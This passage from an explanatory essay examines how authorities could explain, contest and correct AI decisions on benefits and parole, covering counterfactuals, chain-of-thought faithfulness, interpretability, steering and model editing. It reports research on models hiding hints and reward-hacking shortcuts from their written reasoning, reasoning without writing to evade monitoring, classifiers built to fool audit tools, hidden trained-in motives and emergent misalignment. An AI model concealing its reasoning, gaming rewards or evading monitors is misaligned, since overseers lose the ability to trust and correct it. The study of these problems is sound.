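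Researchers have found the same problem in realistic models. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, and that practitioners resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb. Adebayo and colleagues ran a simpler test on saliency maps in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

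### Why Rudin thinks such explanations must be wrong

Rudin's objection applies to any method of explaining a network after it has decided. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. If people could understand such an explanation, the authority could use it to decide instead of the network. Ribeiro and colleagues concede much of this, saying that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

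She then considers an explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows in advance which one, so she concludes that people cannot trust the explanation or the network behind it. An authority that decides 200,000 claims a year would give 20,000 wrong explanations. It could catch these by checking, for each claimant, whether the explanation leads to the network's actual decision, but even when it does, the network may have decided for different reasons.

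Rudin illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses age and criminal history but not race. In the American data she has worked with, race is correlated with both, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions fairly well using the false explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In her view, COMPAS may be non-linear and may reflect race only through age and criminal history. This wouldn't make its scores fair, since unequal effects on two groups can matter whether or not a program uses race, but it would change what needs fixing.

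An explanation can also hide the input that determined a decision. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race to decide about real people but switched to a harmless input whenever they detected the artificial cases that LIME and a Shapley-based method generate. The explanations then named the harmless input instead of race. A supplier might do this to pass an audit, though an authority that wrote its own software would have little reason to.

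Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations meant to represent the whole network. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which concerns only two sets of inputs and can be exactly right about both. She proposes replacing the network with a readable model. This depends on the readable model being as accurate as the network, which she thinks is usually possible for tabular data.

### What does a person contesting a decision need to know?

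Sometimes only the inputs matter. COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A prisoner who finds an error needs to know whether it changed the result. The authority can find out by rerunning the program with the correct answer, and nobody has to understand the calculation to do this.

A person who objects to the criteria needs to know more than that €86 less income would have reversed the refusal, because this doesn't show whether the network also gives weight to the applicant's neighbourhood. If the applicant already suspects that it does, the authority can rerun the application with only the address changed and see whether the decision changes. But they can't test for a criterion that nobody has thought of, and a network with hundreds of inputs may respond to combinations that nobody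 would suspect.

Even a perfect explanation of how the network reached its decision may not give a claimant a justification for it, because no analysis of the network can show that people living alone *should* have a lower limit.

Counterfactuals are therefore enough to settle many disputes about facts, so Rudin's conclusion is too sweeping for those cases. But they are not enough to settle whether the criteria are lawful, or for an authority to find out who else a fault has affected.

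### Reasons that language models write themselves

Language models can state reasons in ordinary sentences, which seems to avoid the problem. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. An official who reads these steps might take them for how the model actually reached its decision.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

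In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Surprisingly, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

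Young repeated the experiment on twelve models with downloadable weights. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

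These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored higher in Young's, at 74.8%. He attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment, and the version of the model may also have changed. The overall rate also depended on how the same cases were judged. It was 69.7% by one method and 82.6% by another that began with a keyword search. So these figures are better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often explanations are true.

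How often models acknowledged a hint depended on its type. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Case files often contain information like the last two types, such as a caseworker's note that a claimant "seems evasive" or a refusal from the previous year. Either could sway a model's decision without appearing in its explanation, which might mention only income and household size.

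Young also found, using a rougher keyword count, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A claimant would normally receive a letter based on the final answer, the less informative of the two texts. An authority that uses such a model should at least keep the chain of thought and disclose it on appeal.

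The problem also occurs without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests on standard questions. One sign of an unfaithful explanation is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. A benefit office could run a similar check by asking a model whether a household qualifies and, separately, whether it fails to qualify.

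### How training can hide a model's reasons

If a model's written reasoning reveals that it cheated, a developer may be tempted to penalise the model for writing that reasoning. Google estimated the effect of training that acts directly on the chain of thought by analysing a small existing run that was not part of any released model. In that run, the model sometimes took shortcuts, earning a high score without doing the task properly.

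*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

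If an authority buys a model and adapts it by rewarding explanations that reviewers like, the explanations may become more acceptable while the decisions stay the same.

### How far can officials still rely on written reasoning?

A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without writing the steps down and cannot easily choose what to leave out. Both conditions held fairly well until recently. As late as March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

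By December, however, several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

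AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Since the models were following an explicit instruction, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

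In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without writing, while later training can give them more control over what they write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect chains of thought to keep becoming a weaker guide to models' reasoning as models grow more capable.

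Many public decisions are probably quick enough for a current model to make without writing down the considerations that settle them. Checking one household against an income limit, for example, takes a person a few minutes. The 40-minute figure comes from mathematics problems, which are only a rough guide to benefit claims, but it leaves little reason to assume that the steps a model writes down are the ones that led to its decision.

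Written reasoning still has uses. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Mikulik and colleagues (2025) recommended reading chains of thought alongside other safeguards, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning. An official has good grounds to stop a decision if the chain of thought mentions a claimant's nationality, but learns much less if it doesn't.

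An official can also treat the model's explanation as a draft argument and check whether the facts are in the file and the cited rule supports the result. A sound argument may justify the decision even if the model reached it some other way, though it won't meet a legal duty to disclose the actual grounds. To find out whether a caseworker's remark changed the decision, the official should delete the remark and run the case again, several times if the model's answers vary.

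## Can researchers read a decision from inside the network?

An authority that deletes a caseworker's remark and runs the case again learns whether the remark changed the decision, but not what the network did with it. To find that out, researchers study the network's weights together with its activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes a case. Anyone who has the weights can see all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what algorithm the network is carrying out. The field that attempts this is called mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers have fully worked out a few very small networks and parts of some large ones.

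### A network that researchers worked out completely

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a network with roughly 200,000 weights that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The sums wrap around at 113 just as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30% of all possible sums without choosing a method of addition for it, and it eventually got the others right as well.

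From the weights and activations, the researchers found that the network places the numbers on circles and uses sines and cosines to add them. On a 12-hour clock the method would work like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The network holds the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself.
2. Combine them with the school identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is the position of 450°, which is the same as 90°.
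3. Give each possible answer the score cos(x + y − z), where z is that answer's angle. Three o'clock scores 1, two and four o'clock score 0.87, and the rest score less. The highest score wins.

With 113 hours, one circle isn't enough, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. The network used five circles and added up their scores. Adding 1 moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

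The researchers then checked this account against the network. Cosines of the predicted form explained about 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the five frequencies ruined its answers, while removing all the others slightly improved them.

The conditions were unusually good. The researchers knew the right answers, mathematicians already understood the pattern, and the researchers could try all 12,769 possible inputs. Even so, the result did not carry over to similar networks. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that small design changes could lead a network to learn a different method for the same sums. An authority that retrains its network every year might therefore need a new explanation of how it works each time.

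### Features, and why a single neuron can mislead

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm to look for in a large network, so researchers usually begin by asking what the activations represent. The obvious place to look is a single hidden unit, or neuron, but early results were discouraging. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The standard explanation is superposition, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes as an expected result of training. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so each neuron helps to encode several unrelated features.

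A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to represent: whether an applicant is a pensioner, a student or a refugee. Each feature can have its own pair of activations:

- pensioner: (1, 0)
- student: (−0.5, 0.87)
- refugee: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the results. For a student, this gives 1 for "student" and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and a ReLU changes the negative numbers to zero. Three features fit into two neurons as long as they rarely occur together. If the applicant is both a pensioner and a student, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the results for those two features are 0.5 instead of 1. The first neuron is positive for pensioners and has the same negative value for students and refugees, so someone who looked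 only at that neuron could not tell students from refugees.

To recover the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

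The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active for any one input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The columns of W₂ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns. An early sparse autoencoder split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

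People or other AI models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The formula does not require the features to be the ones the network uses. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, some common quality measures did not reliably distinguish the results from those for trained networks. Some saliency maps failed a similar test.

The features are also incomplete. In 2024 OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features to reconstruct GPT-4's activations, then ran the model with the reconstruction in place of the originals. It performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Much of what the autoencoder missed therefore contributed to GPT-4's performance.

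### Tracing one answer

A list of active features has the same weakness that Rudin found in saliency maps, since it doesn't show how the network uses those features. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, a method that addresses this. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the neurons of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the answer.

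In the benefit office's network, these contributions are the terms of the sums that produce units A and B and then the score. A large model has too many contributions to read, so a program discards the weak ones and researchers group the rest by hand.

Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". The researchers then swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation, because the graph correctly predicted the effect of a change before the researchers made it.

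The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in successful cases it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also did not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words a language model draws on. A graph could therefore show that a model had used a sentence about missing payslips, but not why it had used that sentence rather than the bank statements.

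Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that attention can decide a model's answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for harm had combined with features for refusal to draw attention away from the correct option. Weakening one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which confirmed most of this explanation. The added sentence changed the answers without changing any facts in the questions, and a hostile remark in a case file might conceivably do the same.

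### Setbacks, and a change of aims

If features reveal what a model is doing, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages. It compared detectors built from sparse autoencoder features with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of message absent from its training data. The feature-based detectors did clearly worse on those new kinds. Training autoencoders specially on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

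Such a probe tests something narrower than an attribution graph does. It could show that a benefit network's activations contain the applicant's nationality, but not that the nationality affected the refusal.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a wider change by the same team, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team, whose long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

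Neither team has shown that a complete account is impossible, but both laboratories have made other work their priority, which matters to any authority waiting for such an account.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models designed to be easier to interpret. Training had kept nearly all the weights at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They searched for the smallest set of parts that could do a particular task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished the two kinds, and an attention step copied the result to the end of the text. These parts could do this task when the researchers disabled everything else, and the model failed at it when they disabled these parts.

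On average, these sets of parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that performed equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An authority might accept the extra computing for a narrow task, but it could not get a readable model that reads case files as well as current models do.

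### Describing activations in words

Several methods published in 2026 produce a description in English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation (here a long list of numbers from one layer at one word) and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for small rebuilding errors, and the researchers measure success as

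1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The natural language autoencoders tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

The descriptions can still be useful. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question, and it later outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

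The method has also helped with a harder task, in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions but had no access to the training data, and in less than 3% without the descriptions. Even with the descriptions, it failed in at least 85% of attempts, so a model may still have a hidden motivation when the auditor finds none.

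The descriptions are sometimes false. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, which are what a claimant would care about.

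Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, blame the scoring method. Successfully rebuilding an activation from a description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. A case number likewise lets an office find the right file without describing its contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for the crudest version of this problem, a private code between the two copies. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, rebuilding became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But another of their results supports Šekrst and Geld. Deleting false statements related to the text generally harmed rebuilding more than deleting unrelated ones did. Evidently a false statement can help to identify an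 activation, and training then favors keeping it.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. In the Anthropic study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method rewards a description for fitting the whole range of activations compatible with it. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

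Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first recover the text behind an activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it. This method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points better. However, it mainly recovers the text the model was given. A claimant already knows what is in the file and wants to know what the model concluded from it.

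Some of this work uses "faithful" in a narrower sense. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a faithful description as one whose claims are all true of the activation and grounded in it, and the definition explicitly excludes the computation that follows. A description could pass that test by correctly stating that an activation represents the applicant's divorce, even if the divorce had no effect on the decision.

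Words may also capture only part of what a model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. It concludes that these concepts make up a small, privileged part of the model's activity, with much more automatic processing beneath them.

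### Are single neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the reason for building most of these tools. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, argues that researchers misread it and that most neurons can be understood directly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

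The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted as two separate units. Roughly 90% of these units have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

On this view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things expanded from one starting point. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the combination arbitrary. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on the weakest activation that counts and on what one regards as a single job.

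Other groups have reached compatible results using different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits using neurons alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

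They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron may still contribute different concepts in different cases, so an official could not look up its label and apply it to every file.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied a model in which only some groups of neurons, called experts, process each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations each time the experts ran raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage that activates a neuron for Colorado differs from most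 random text by its subject alone. In a stricter test, activity simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching a neuron off.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that appeared within weeks, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with size in the three other families with the standard design, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

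These findings are compatible, because most neurons may have a clear function even when one answer depends on far too many neurons for anyone to follow. In Lipton's terms, such a network would be decomposable but not simulatable, like a rule base with very many clear rules.

The test data matter too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted to look inside networks partly because models behave unexpectedly outside their training data. A neuron's description based on ordinary text may not hold for a badly scanned, handwritten housing-cost statement, so an authority would have to check the descriptions on its own files.

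It is also unclear how much the labels help in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had earlier found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders.

### How much of one decision could anyone account for today?

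Researchers can read the whole decision from inside the benefit office's nine-number network. The applicant who lives alone on €780 was refused because both hidden units gave zero, which left only the constant −0.1. For a one-person household, unit A falls to zero at €750, and unit B doesn't start to rise until €889. Anyone can check this account by hand. Because it covers every income, it also explains why the after-the-fact methods gave conflicting explanations for this applicant.

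Researchers can do something similar for a single case in a larger network of the same type. Once a program has recorded which ReLU units are on and off, the score can be written as an exact weighted sum of the inputs. This formula holds only until a change in the inputs switches one of the units, so in a network with thousands of units, researchers may learn little from it about anyone else, or even about the same person next month.

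Suppose a large language model reads a parole file of 3,000 tokens, roughly five pages, and recommends against release. If it needs as many neurons per token as the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000, the recommendation involves about 858 million neuron activations, not counting attention. Natural language autoencoders would not reduce this to a readable length. If each description had 300 tokens, describing a single layer at every token would take 900,000 tokens, the length of several long novels. Anthropic itself calls the method impractical for every token of a long transcript.

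Attribution graphs are selective, but they take skilled work. An authority that decided 200,000 claims a year would need about 350 full-time analysts to produce a graph for each claim, if each graph took three hours. That assumes a case file takes no longer than a prompt of a few dozen words. Even then, three-quarters of the graphs might reveal little. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* contains a guess, from about 2025, that fewer than 150 people in the world worked full time on interpretability. AI agents now do some of this work, including writing descriptions of neurons, so the number of experts may soon matter less, though somebody would still have to check the agents' output.

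Only people with the weights can do any of this. If the authority rents a closed model, only the supplier has them, and the supplier has an interest in the result. If the authority runs a model with downloadable weights, a court could appoint an independent expert, who could use the code and trained autoencoders that Anthropic has released for several open models. In both cases the prisoner would depend on an expert.

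A more realistic use is to investigate one suspicion in one disputed case. Say the prisoner believes that the model counted the neighbourhood they would return to. An expert could look for features or neurons that represent the neighbourhood, switch them off and run the file again. If the recommendation changes, and switching off a similar number of unrelated neurons doesn't change it, the prisoner has good evidence. If it stays the same, the result is less informative, because the expert may have missed some of the neurons involved. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The expert should first try deleting the address from the file, which is easier, though it won't help if the model can infer the neighbourhood from the name of a school.

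Suppose instead that the expert offers a full account of the recommendation. There are several ways to test whether it is complete:

- Disable everything that the account leaves out. The recommendation should stay the same, as it did in OpenAI's sparse models.
- Disable the parts that it names. The recommendation should change.
- Run a second file that differs in one respect, such as the number of previous offences, and copy the activations that supposedly represent this number into the first run. The result should change just as the account predicts. Seet and colleagues describe this kind of exchange as a way to make such an account falsifiable.
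- Compare the unexplained remainder with the margin of the decision.

The tax office's example illustrates the last test. One return scored 70, and the office audits returns that score 50 or more. If the named features account for 62 points and 8 remain unexplained, the named features were enough to trigger the audit. If they account for 45 and 25 remain unexplained, the audit depended on the unexplained points, even though the account covers almost two-thirds of the score. An appeal body can't determine which case applies from a figure such as 80% of variance, averaged over many texts.

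Passing all four tests on one file would make the account credible for that file and similar ones. Nanda and colleagues could go further because they could try every possible sum, but nobody can try every possible parole file. An untested combination of facts could still activate a part of the network that the account leaves out.

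## Can a network's behaviour be corrected and guaranteed?

Suppose an expert shows that a model counted a prisoner's neighbourhood against release. The authority then has to remove this influence without disturbing the model's other recommendations, and it may want proof that the influence is gone. Developers can change a network's behaviour through its training data, rewards, instructions, activations or weights, but each method usually changes other behaviour too. Proof is possible only for fairly small networks, and only for properties that somebody can state exactly.

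### Training data and reward

If past caseworkers were too strict with people living alone, the benefit office could correct those decisions in its records and train a new network. The corrected records may affect every weight, so nobody can say in advance exactly which decisions will change. The random starting weights also affect the result. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained networks that differed only in these starting weights. The networks did equally well on standard tests but differed on tests that resembled real use more closely.

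Developers also train language models with a reward. Each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is only a measurable substitute for what the developer wants. If an office rewarded a model for decisions that nobody appealed, training would favour correct decisions but also favour refusing people who rarely appeal.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current practice as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and train again. For example, training on many texts in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. When Goodfire broke down the effect of one text into features, it found that training would also strengthen features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".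 Similarly, past benefit decisions reflect both the income limit and the habits of the caseworkers who applied it.

Deleting the pirate component from each update doesn't work, because training produces the same behaviour in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms can select what a model learns from each example, but that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours.

### Further training

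A developer can continue training an existing network on new examples instead of starting again. When the supervisor continued training the benefit office's network on one family's case, all nine numbers changed, and the income limits for single people and five-person households fell too.

The side effects can reach much further in a language model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026.

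According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws. Nobody has shown that training on unlawful refusals has a similar effect, but an authority that adapts a model using old case files should test it on much more than benefit claims.

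Further training can also repair this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, although somebody has to notice the problem first. An authority can look for side effects by running the old and new versions on last year's 200,000 claims and examining every decision that changed. This won't reveal changes that affect only the kinds of case that didn't come up last year.

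### Instructions

A language model also responds to instructions in ordinary words, such as "disregard the address". These change the model's input but not its weights, so an official can read them, revise them in a minute and withdraw them completely.

However, an instruction makes the behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. The model receives the authority's instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can also affect its behaviour. In 2026, AI agents deployed by several companies went beyond their instructions.

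### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps, which are to choose a concept, find its direction in the activations and add that direction as the model produces its answer. A common way of finding the direction w is to subtract one average from another:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

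new activation = old activation + α × w

The number α sets the strength. The weights stay the same, so the authority can stop steering at any time.

The two-neuron example from the discussion of superposition shows how steering can have side effects. That network represented "pensioner" as (1, 0) and "student" as (−0.5, 0.87). Adding the pensioner direction to a student's activations gives (0.5, 0.87). The reading for "pensioner" rises to 0.5, as intended, but the reading for "student" falls from 1 to 0.5.

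*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering to both instructions and further training, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to make the models' answers include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a set of 500. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low.

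| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.894 |
| Best form of further training | 0.741 |
| Best steering method | 0.543 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

With every steering method, greater strength made the answers less relevant to the request.

Work published in 2026 has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, when labelled examples were used to select and name the features. But LoRA had scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that varies the steering strength from token to token, imitating how a written instruction affects the activations. It compared favourably with instructions at including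 concepts and at giving a model a personality, but instructions remained better for complex requests. A benefit office's requests would mostly be complex, since benefit law consists largely of conditions and exceptions.

Steering is also unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the same direction worked on some inputs but had a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. The 2026 paper also reports that steering can cause the kind of broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues produced by training.

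### Editing a fact in the weights

Model editing changes a few weights directly in order to replace one fact. A well-known method, ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats part of a language model as a lookup table. A subject, such as the Louvre, produces a list of numbers k, and the weights W turn k into another list that carries what the model has stored about the subject. To store a new fact, the method changes W so that k produces a new list, v*. In its simplest form the change is

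new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edit also shifts the output for any other subject whose list k₂ overlaps with k, by (v* − Wk) × (kᵀk₂)/(kᵀk). If the fraction (kᵀk₂)/(kᵀk) is 0.3, that subject receives 30% of the change. ROME's full formula gives the change that least disturbs a large sample of other subjects, but some disturbance remains. In 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. If a text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model could also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace.

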